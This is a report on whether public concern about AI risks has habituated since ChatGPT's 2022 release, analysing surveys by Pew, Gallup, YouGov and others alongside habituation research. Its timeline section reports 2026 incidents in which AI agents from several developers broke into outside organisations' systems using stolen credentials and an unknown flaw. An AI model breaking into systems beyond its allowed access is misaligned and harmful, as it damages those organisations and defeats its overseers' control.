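# Does the public get used to AI risks? Habituation, shifting baselines and concern since 2022

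## The question and the argument behind it

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try. Since then a large part of the world's population has come into steady contact with artificial intelligence (AI). People use it at work and at home, and they see news about its achievements, its failures and warnings about where it may lead. In this report, "exposure" means contact with AI through either use or the news.

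One prediction is that exposure to a danger dulls people's alarm. Someone who has shrugged off fifty chatbot errors shrugs off the next one too, and a report of an AI system breaking into a company's servers, which would have sounded like science fiction in 2021, becomes routine news. The rival prediction is that exposure makes people more wary. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case checks the next citation, and people who read about repeated break-ins start to ask who is in charge of these systems. Both could be true of the same person, who might relax about chatbots while growing more nervous about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves).

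The disagreement matters in practice because OpenAI bases its model release policy on an assumption close to the second prediction, that encountering AI early, while it is still fairly weak, helps a society adapt.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually stronger models and learns from each, instead of working in private towards a single very powerful one. It gave an early defence of the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems generally smarter than humans. The company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI wanted to avoid a situation in which the world has one chance to get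 things right.

A fuller version, in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, turns on the shape of progress. The company once pictured AGI as a sudden event. On that picture the sensible course is to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one, and release helps safety. (Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the history. GPT-2 came out in stages, Brundage points out in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, so the cautious release was already iterative.)

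In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", which takes time. He added that this is not the company's only safety strategy, and that there will be periods when developers and governments must solve serious problems before going further. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond this by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. OpenAI's policy is therefore more guarded than releasing everything and letting people get used to it.

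It does ask the public to put up with some harm. In October 2026 Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, though not a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). A month later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, he described the incidents as lessons and defended contact with reality as the only known way to make the technology safe (凤凰网, 2026, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, a Chinese summary of a New York Times report). To tolerate small harms and refuse large ones, people have to distinguish between them, and whether they can is one of the main points in dispute.

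Iterative deployment lets engineers learn how people misuse a model and where it breaks, and it lets the public learn what AI is like. The worry about dulled alarm applies only to the public's learning, because engineers can fix the next model even if the public has lost interest. Adaptation also doesn't always depend on fear. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built things like seatbelts around it. Drivers who buckle up out of habit are protected without being alarmed.

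### The pessimistic argument in four premises

The case against early exposure is easier to judge when its steps stand apart.

1. The public meets many mild AI failures before it meets a grave one.
2. Repetition lowers people's alarm, or raises the standard an event must reach before it alarms them.
3. The lowered alarm carries over to graver events.
4. Precautions depend on public alarm.

The conclusion is that early exposure costs vigilance, and that the loss falls at the moment when vigilance would be worth most.

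Supporters of iterative deployment also rely on premise 1. If AI improves in small steps, there will be a series of weak and faulty systems to learn from, but the pessimist expects those same systems to numb people. If progress comes in a jump, neither argument applies, because the public would face a grave failure before it had learned much from weaker systems or been numbed much by them.

Premise 2 contains two different claims. One is that people may react less strongly to events they still judge to be just as bad. The other is that their standard for what counts as a warning may change, so that an event they would once have seen as a warning no longer qualifies. The two problems would need different remedies. A new kind of event might restore a weakened reaction, but a changed standard may go unnoticed unless someone recorded the old one.

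The argument probably depends most on premise 3. Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 in full and still think that a serious AI accident would frighten people. Similarly, people get used to a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast, but that matters only if they also stay in bed during a fire.

As for premise 4, public alarm is one of several things that can lead to precautions. Engineers, insurers, courts and regulators can all act even when the public is not paying attention.

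Several processes from psychology and the study of risk could make these premises true or false.

| Process | What happens | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens | Supports 2; 3 depends on how far the weakening spreads |
| Sensitisation | The response to a repeated stimulus grows | Counts against 2 |
| Shifting baseline | The standard of what is normal follows recent experience | Supports 2 |
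| AI effect | People stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it | Supports 2, for achievements |
| Familiarity and dread | Familiar risks worry people less; uncontrollable and catastrophic ones worry them more | Familiarity supports 2; dread counts against 3 |
| Signal value | An accident tells people something about the chance of worse ones | Counts against 2 and 3 when it is high |
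| Near misses and false alarms | Harmless outcomes reassure people, or make them distrust the next warning | Mostly support 2 and 3 |
| Limited attention | Other issues crowd AI out | Weakens the link from alarm to precaution in 4 |

The moving standard also has a version specific to AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander set out in an essay on danger signs.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only that early exposure has a downside. Polls can't test this directly, because the comparison is with a hypothetical world in which people encountered AI late and all at once. Their reactions would be fresher in that world, but they would also know less about AI.

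### What the public has met since 2022

Part of premise 1 is documented. In the outline below, the figures for ChatGPT's use come from *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The incidents of July to September 2026 come from *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), published by the Associated Press.

- November 2022: OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a research preview. It had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months.
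- November 2023 to October 2025: ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million to 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*.
- July 2026: OpenAI announced that one of its systems, during a test, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. It used stolen credentials and a software flaw that nobody had known about. Nine days later Anthropic, a rival developer, said its models had broken into three organisations during security tests.
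- August and September 2026: Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins. Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of a new one.
- October 2026: Altman said that more incidents were on the way to disclosure, none as serious as those already public, and called them "a sign of things to come", according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*. By then ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.
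- November 2026: A run of hacks that used AI, or seemed to, shared the headlines with an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. On the 30th, Anthropic said it was putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

None of these break-ins was the catastrophe that safety researchers fear, so premise 1 fits the record so far. The outcomes were mild, but the Hugging Face system still found and exploited an unknown flaw, which is hard to do. People can also draw different lessons from the same news. Ortutay notes that industry critics blame many of the episodes on poor security at the companies, and a reader who agrees with them learns to distrust careless firms more than to fear AI.

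The two delays are relevant to premise 4. OpenAI postponed its model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its delay was not a response to any specific security incident. Both companies acted after months of alarming headlines, so although the delays look like precaution without public pressure, it is hard to know what the companies would have done if the public had been indifferent.

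### Concern, salience, vigilance and accuracy

People who argue about whether the public is "getting used to" AI often run together four things that can move separately.

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when surveyed. Salience is how high AI ranks among the issues they think about or vote on. A voter can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying and then choose a candidate based on food prices. Vigilance is readiness to notice signs of danger and act on them, by checking, avoiding the danger or demanding safeguards. An accountant may check every figure a chatbot produces without worrying much about AI. Accuracy is whether a person's beliefs about the risk are correct, which polls about worry can't establish.

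The pessimistic argument is about vigilance, but most of the available evidence is about opinions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used a database of public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know or believe about AI, 7% with behaviour and 4% with feelings. They also warn that attitudes do not translate directly into action. Measured concern could therefore stay flat while people become more or less careful.

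A fall in concern may be a mistake or a sound correction. GPT-2 is a fair example of a correction. In 2019 it was reasonable to wonder whether a machine that wrote passable paragraphs would flood the world with deception. Altman now calls the fear of releasing it "a misplaced worry", and anyone who shared that fear and later dropped it was following the evidence. (The original caution may still have been wise, given what people knew then.)

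A newspaper reader in September 2026 would be mistaken to conclude from two incidents that rogue agents are harmless. The Australian portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. An attempt on a US Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI's agents, failed. The harm was small because of what the portal happened to hold and because one attack didn't work, and neither fact is much evidence about the next target.

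### How a repeated survey question works

Much of the evidence about public concern comes from surveys that ask the same question year after year. How reliable the resulting trend is depends first on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so a thousand people's answers can represent the views of millions, within a margin of error. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually through a website that pays them to answer surveys. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the population's age, sex and education, but they can't easily correct for the likelihood that people who take paid online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology. Of the 112 AI studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

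Survey results also vary by chance. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031). The margin for the difference between two such surveys is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. A pollster can ask how worried people are about AI, or whether they are more worried than excited. On the second question, someone who finds a chatbot useful may move from "more worried" to "equally both" without becoming less worried. The answer options matter too. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. A headline based on only the first two figures would leave out the largest group.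 Even when the wording stays the same, people's idea of "AI" may change. Respondents may have pictured a film robot in 2021 and their own phone in 2026.

Most tracking surveys use a new sample each time, which shows how concern has changed across the population. If 500 of 1,000 people are concerned in both years, perhaps nobody changed, or perhaps 150 stopped being concerned while another 150 started. Researchers can tell these cases apart only with a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. They need one to study habituation, because it is a change within a person. But some panel members drop out, and repeated questions about AI may lead those who stay to start noticing it in the news.

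Good long-running survey series are rare. A German project questioned about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024, and Britain has had several official trackers, but as of January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no tracker that had followed American attitudes to AI over time. Even an ideal series would not show what caused a change in concern, because ChatGPT reached everyone at about the same time, along with inflation, elections and wars, and there is no comparison group of people who never heard of it. To find out how repetition itself affects alarm, researchers have to run experiments in which they control who sees what, and how often.

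## What surveys since 2021 show about concern

If the public were getting used to AI, polls would probably show concern jumping when ChatGPT and its rivals arrived, then falling year by year. It would fall fastest among the people who encounter AI most often. If exposure made people warier instead, concern would keep rising, and fastest in those same groups. If people made up their minds in the first few months and kept to them, concern would jump and then stay level.

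Concern among Americans as a whole most closely fits a jump followed by a level stretch, although several polls found it rising again in 2025 and 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen year by year. Adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, have become much more worried.

### The main American series

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest run of comparable answers. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good and also allow a middle answer. Their latest results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) asks about good and harm in people's day-to-day lives but allows no middle answer. It asked again that September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*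 (2026).

YouGov, a company that polls volunteers online, has asked about AI causing the end of the human race. It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and another 1,989 in November 2023. It asked again two years later, along with a milder question about whether AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov, 2025). It repeated the milder question in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

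| Answer counted | Pollster | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | | | 46% (April), 43% (November) | | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |
| Effects on society will be negative | YouGov | | | | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
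| More harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | | | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Workers concerned that AI will make their job obsolete | Quinnipiac University | | | 24% (May) | | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
| Workers concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay | YouGov | | | 35% (July) | 35% (March), 34% (August) | 35% (June) | 36% (April) |

The jump in the Pew series came between December 2022 and August 2023. In the 2022 survey, which ran from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% of people were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By the first week of August 2023, the figure was 52%. The release itself therefore had little immediate effect, and opinion moved in the months when people were trying the chatbot and reading about it. Pew Research Center gives its 2026 survey a margin of error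 of 1.8 points, so the margin for a difference between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2). The 14-point rise is far outside that margin, while the differences among the four readings since 2023 are all within it.

The other pollsters found more movement after 2023. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell by nine points and then rose by eight. In YouGov's polls, worry about human extinction fell and then partly recovered, and the share expecting bad effects on society rose by 13 points in the six months to June 2025 before levelling off. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose by 11 points in a year and then stopped rising. Together, the American polls show a jump in 2023, a plateau or a dip through 2024, and a renewed rise in 2025 and 2026.

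Some of the renewed rise came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the share giving Quinnipiac University no answer on daily life fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. On net, then, the undecided account for 7 of the 11 points. The same thing happened in a separate series from an American group that promotes medical research. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the share who see AI mainly as a risk to their quality of life rose from about 33% to 49%, the share who see mainly benefits fell from about 52% to 43%, and "not sure" dropped to around 9%. (The start of that series is uncertain. The group dates its first reading to 2020, but the source note on one of its charts gives August 2023.)

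*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, in which negative answers outnumber positive ones whether or not the pollster offered a middle option. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Much of that change came from a fall in the share of Americans who say they are more excited than concerned, which halved to 9%.

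### Was the dip habituation?

The best evidence that Americans got used to AI, at least for a while, comes from 2023 to early 2025. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew fourfold between November 2023 and February 2025, and over roughly the same period fewer people told Gallup that AI was harmful and fewer told YouGov that it might end humanity. In YouGov's polls, the share "not at all concerned" about extinction rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November. The later recovery in concern doesn't rule out habituation, because a weakened reaction can revive when something new comes along.

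The dip has other possible explanations, though. YouGov's April 2023 poll took place less than two weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the series starts at an unusually anxious time. People may also have changed their minds about the risks, rather than grown used to them, after two years of using chatbots for tasks like drafting emails and seeing none of the disasters predicted in spring 2023. And Pew's surveys showed almost no dip.

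The recovery is harder to explain by habituation. Exposure kept growing in 2025 and 2026, so if repetition had calmed the public, concern should have kept falling. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, the most obvious shock that could have interrupted habituation, came too late to explain the recovery. YouGov found worry rising between March and June 2025, and the 2026 surveys by Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew took place in March, May and June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. In September, after several more disclosures, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it called little changed from March.

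Expected job losses seem to be a better explanation. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who think AI will reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup found a smaller rise over the past year, from 73% to 79%, in the share who expect job losses over the next decade. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Someone who first used AI for fun and now competes with it for work has had more exposure to it, but also a different kind of exposure.

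It is less clear whether workers have grown more afraid for their own jobs. The share who are worried dipped and then rose to 30% in Quinnipiac's polls, but has stayed between 34% and 36% in YouGov's since 2023. Quinnipiac asks about a job becoming obsolete, while YouGov also counts lost hours or pay. The share of workers expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry has swung much more in YouGov's polls, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and back up to 41% in April 2026. YouGov's steady figure for personal job worry is one of the few results that could still support the view that the public has grown used to AI risks, since AI became able to do much more office work over the same three years. But most people may simply think that AI threatens other people's jobs.

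Few Americans describe themselves as indifferent to AI. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list. The most common was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%), while 23% chose "scared" and 11% "indifferent". A single poll can't show whether indifference is growing, but at 11% it can't yet be the public's main reaction. Habituation may have contributed to the 2024 dip in concern, but if so, the effect was small and faded while people's use of AI was still growing each month.

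### Younger and older adults

The national figure has been level since 2023, but it combines a large rise in concern in some age groups with a large fall in others. The table gives McClain and Park's figures for the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
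| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in every year up to 2025. Their concern rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, when Pew found a majority of them concerned for the first time. Over the same period, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points, and they are now the least worried. Results for age groups vary more by chance than those for the full sample because fewer people are surveyed in each group. If each group had 500 people, the margin of error for a change between two surveys would be about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either change.

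Turnover may explain a little of the change among the young and among people aged 50 to 64, but many people in both groups must have changed their minds. Someone aged 28 in 2023 had left the young group by 2026, and someone aged 16 had joined it, but only about a quarter of a 12-year age band turns over in three years. If everyone who stayed had kept the same opinion, concern among the newcomers would need to be 52 points higher than among the people they replaced (13 ÷ 0.25), which would put it above 90%. The same calculation for the 50-to-64 group gives a gap of 60 points.

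Other surveys found the same thing among the young. The share of adults aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, which tracks Pew's figures closely, including the small dip in 2024. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose while the figure for all adults was falling by nine points, so older adults must have relaxed by even more than nine. Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20% in the latest year. In Research!America's 2026 poll, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 saw AI mainly as a risk. (Only 37% of those aged 25 to 34 did, a gap so large between neighbouring groups that it may partly be noise.)

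*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults are also more pessimistic than in 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health. This finding comes from the same June 2026 survey as Pew's main question, so it is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest that young adults' concern covers more than jobs.

All this counts heavily against the idea that contact with AI generally dulls concern. Young adults have grown up with AI in their schoolwork and on their phones, so if repeated exposure calmed people, they should be the first to become less concerned. But age is only a rough proxy for exposure. People in their twenties are also looking for first jobs, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to McClain and Park. Their job prospects may be making them more worried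 despite their familiarity with chatbots.

The 50-to-64 group provides the strongest evidence for habituation. Its concern rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023, then fell by three, four and five points in the next three surveys, which is nearly the pattern habituation would produce. The share who were more excited than concerned stayed at 7% or 8% throughout, so those who stopped being mainly concerned must nearly all have moved to "equally both". They may have found AI useful while still distrusting it, or their alarm may have worn down.

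The same generation has become more pessimistic on other questions. In Gallup's latest survey, 84% of adults aged 45 to 59 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 75% a year before. If repetition had dulled their alarm in general, that figure should have fallen too. People in late middle age seem to have grown more relaxed about AI in daily life but more convinced that it will eliminate jobs. This looks more like a changed opinion about what the danger is than like numbness.

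### Democrats and Republicans

Concern about AI used to be somewhat more common among Republicans than Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows how that gap closed. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, as Roser reports, the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

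The gap is wider on extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. The national figure probably rose too, unless moderates became much less concerned. A YouGov poll from earlier in 2026, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, asked about any technology ending humanity and found a smaller gap, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. The gap was larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

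Neither habituation nor its opposite explains why the change follows party lines, because Democrats and Republicans have had access to the same chatbots and the news about AI has reached both. Trust in whoever is in charge is a more likely cause, since people who trust the government to regulate AI can worry less about it. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A year later, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) described the Democrats' greater doubt about the government as a reversal of the earlier pattern.

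Politics can't explain all of the change, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. But it may explain some of the decline among Republicans, from a peak of 59% in 2023 to 49% three years later, which could otherwise be mistaken for habituation. Part of the rise among liberals may likewise reflect distrust of the administration and of technology executives close to it.

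Republicans and Democrats still mostly agree about the speed of AI. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. If the public were thoroughly used to rapid progress, most people would presumably have said the pace was about right. But this is one poll, and showing whether concern about the pace is growing would require earlier answers to the same question.

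### Outside the United States

The best international series comes from Ipsos (2026), a polling company that has run five annual surveys on AI and now covers 32 countries. As in Pew's American surveys, attitudes moved suddenly between 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, and have not shifted much since. This is some evidence that American politics did not produce the jump and the plateau. But an average across 32 countries can hide large differences between groups, as the American figures by age show. Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, and these regional differences were large.

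Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so people can report both. Among adults under 35, on average, 52% said AI made them nervous and 56% said it excited them. Both figures were the highest of any age group. Since they add up to 108%, at least 8% of young adults feel both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. On Pew's question, such people can move towards "more concerned" just because they become less excited, and excitement among young Americans fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

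In spring 2025, Pew Research Center found that across 25 countries a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, well below the American figure of 50% that June. Its follow-up in 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found growing awareness of AI and growing concern in some places. Concern was most widespread in high-income countries. Two surveys a year apart can show the direction of change but not whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

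Results were more positive in a Gallup survey from the same month, also of 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that optimism outweighed concern overall, though worry was high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. We can't tell from a single survey whether people in the optimistic countries have got used to AI or were never alarmed.

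Concern about AI is rising in Britain, but few surveys have tracked it consistently over a long period. Aman Navani of the Work Foundation, a research institute, said in July 2026 that British adults increasingly believe AI's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. Worry about employment in general had risen by 13 points in a year, to 54%, so people may be partly blaming AI for a weak job market. In September, after a week of warnings about the technology, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further increase in worry about AI. An earlier YouGov poll found 75% of British adults concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with 29% very concerned. A dedicated tracker began only in 2026, with the survey behind King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will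 create civil unrest, study finds*, so it will take some years to show a trend.

### How much weight the trends can bear

In its first survey, in 2021, Pew Research Center asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn tasks humans do, such as recognising speech or pictures. From 2022 it asked simply about artificial intelligence. Concern moved by only one point between those two surveys. The big jump came a year later, between surveys with identical wording, so the new wording doesn't explain it. The new wording could, however, have hidden a small real change in concern in 2022, or produced that year's three-point fall in excitement. Pew also began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024. Concern was 52% in the last online-only survey and 51% in the first mixed one, so if the switch had an effect, a real change in the other direction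 must have cancelled it.

YouGov's numbers need more caution because its respondents volunteer for paid surveys. Roser left all such polls out of the comparison, citing an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless or joking answers could easily distort a question about human extinction too. A constant error would cancel out when one year is compared with another, so YouGov's trends are probably more reliable than its levels. But the error may not be constant, and the population surveyed also changed, from adults in the 2023 polls to adult citizens in the June 2025 poll. Polls of that size each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the six-point rise in extinction worry between March and June 2025 is only just larger than chance would allow. The evidence for the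 dip is stronger, since Gallup also found one with a randomly recruited panel.

None of the published trends follows the same people over time, although Pew and Gallup could in principle do this because they sample from standing panels. The arithmetic on age groups shows that many people changed their minds, but not which people, or whether those who became less concerned had seen the most AI failures. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) breaks down answers by how much people use AI, which is closer to what a test of habituation requires, but its two surveys are only a few months apart.

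Polls can't show whether the public is as concerned about AI as it should be, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous AI was when each poll was taken. In August 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, which most of them knew as a chatbot. The figure was again 52% in June 2026, weeks before the news of the Hugging Face break-in. If the danger had doubled by then, concern would have halved relative to the danger, and a pessimist could fairly call that dulled alarm. Someone who thinks the public overreacted in 2023 could say instead that the danger had grown to match the concern.

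Pew's answer options also don't measure how strong concern is, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. YouGov's scale does measure strength, and its results are mixed. The share "very concerned" about extinction fell from 19% in April 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Strong concern about nearer dangers grew between March and June 2025, from 58% to 63% for fake video and audio and from 45% to 50% for dependence on technology.

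People can also react only to the progress they notice. In Gallup's surveys, the share who think AI drives worse than people do fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. These are small changes for three years of rapid improvement. People expect even slower progress over the next decade. In spring 2026, 26% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. For diagnosing illness, the figures were 22% and 31%. Someone who expects AI to be about as good at science in 2036 as it is today has little reason to worry more each year, however alert they are.

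## Habituation and its opposite, sensitisation

Experiments can isolate the effect of repetition on alarm in a way that polls can't. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early twentieth century, at first mostly on reflexes. When a bell rings near a cat, for example, the cat turns its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat responds less and less. This is called habituation, when a response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tiredness or dulled senses.

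The example comes from Davis and Egger's encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, which also describes how researchers rule out other explanations. After the cat stops turning, the bell still produces the same electrical activity in the early parts of its hearing system, so it has not gone deaf to the sound. A different stimulus still gets a full response, so its neck muscles aren't tired either.

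### Features of habituation

In 1966 the researchers Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation that hold for many species. Specialists met in 2007 to check the list against forty years of further work. In *Habituation revisited* (2009), Rankin and colleagues made substantial changes to only a few features and added a tenth, that some habituation lasts for hours, days or weeks. Five features matter most for reactions to AI:

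- The weaker the stimulus, the faster or further the response fades. Very strong stimuli may produce no noticeable habituation.
- Frequent repetition makes the response fade faster or further.
- After a pause, the response at least partly recovers.
- A different stimulus, usually a strong one, restores the response to the old one. Psychologists call this dishabituation.
- Habituation spreads to similar stimuli, but only partly.

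Thompson and Spencer emphasised in their list that habituation spreads to similar stimuli. The revised list, which Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) summarise in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, puts the emphasis on habituation being partly specific to the original stimulus. Both are true, so a cat that has got used to one bell may ignore a similar bell but turn its head at a whistle.

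If reactions to AI news followed these rules, people would soon get used to chatbot errors, which are mild and frequent, but would get used to frightening events slowly or not at all. Their alarm would partly return after a few months without AI incidents, or after a strong enough event of a new kind.

In an experiment by Stahlman and colleagues (2011), crabs that had stopped withdrawing from the image of a predator withdrew again after a 50-second noise at 95 decibels, but a ten-second noise at 89 decibels made no significant difference. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September 2026, although that summer's break-ins by AI agents look like the kind of shock that should have renewed people's alarm. Perhaps Americans had not habituated, so there was no lost alarm to restore. Or perhaps break-ins that hurt few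 people were too weak a shock.

### Two processes at once

Some responses grow with repetition, which is called sensitisation. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that a repeated stimulus can set off habituation and sensitisation independently, and that the observed response is their net result. Their evidence came from a leg reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and from rats' startle response to loud sounds.

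The invented numbers below show how this could work. Habituation builds up equally for a mild and an intense stimulus, but the intense one causes much more sensitisation. The response is the starting level (10 for the mild stimulus, 20 for the intense one) minus habituation plus sensitisation.

| Exposure | Habituation | Sensitisation, mild | Response, mild | Sensitisation, intense | Response, intense |
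|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 29 |

The response to the mild stimulus fades from 10 to 4, while the response to the intense one grows from 20 to 29. If sensitisation then disappears during a pause and habituation falls only from 6 to 4, the next intense stimulus produces a response of 16 (20 − 4), which is weaker than the first. The person was habituating even while they seemed to be growing more alarmed, but this became visible only after the sensitisation wore off.

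Davis and Egger report a similar pattern in real animals. Responses to strong stimuli fade more slowly during the repetitions, but when researchers later tested all the animals at the same intensity, those previously exposed to strong stimuli showed the larger drop in response. By analogy, a run of serious AI incidents might alarm people more at the time than a run of chatbot errors, yet leave them less responsive afterwards.

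The theory also explains dishabituation, in which a sudden shock revives a response that had faded. According to lecture slides from Florida State University, the shock temporarily adds sensitisation while the habituation remains. A frightening AI accident could therefore revive public concern for a while without reversing the public's habituation.

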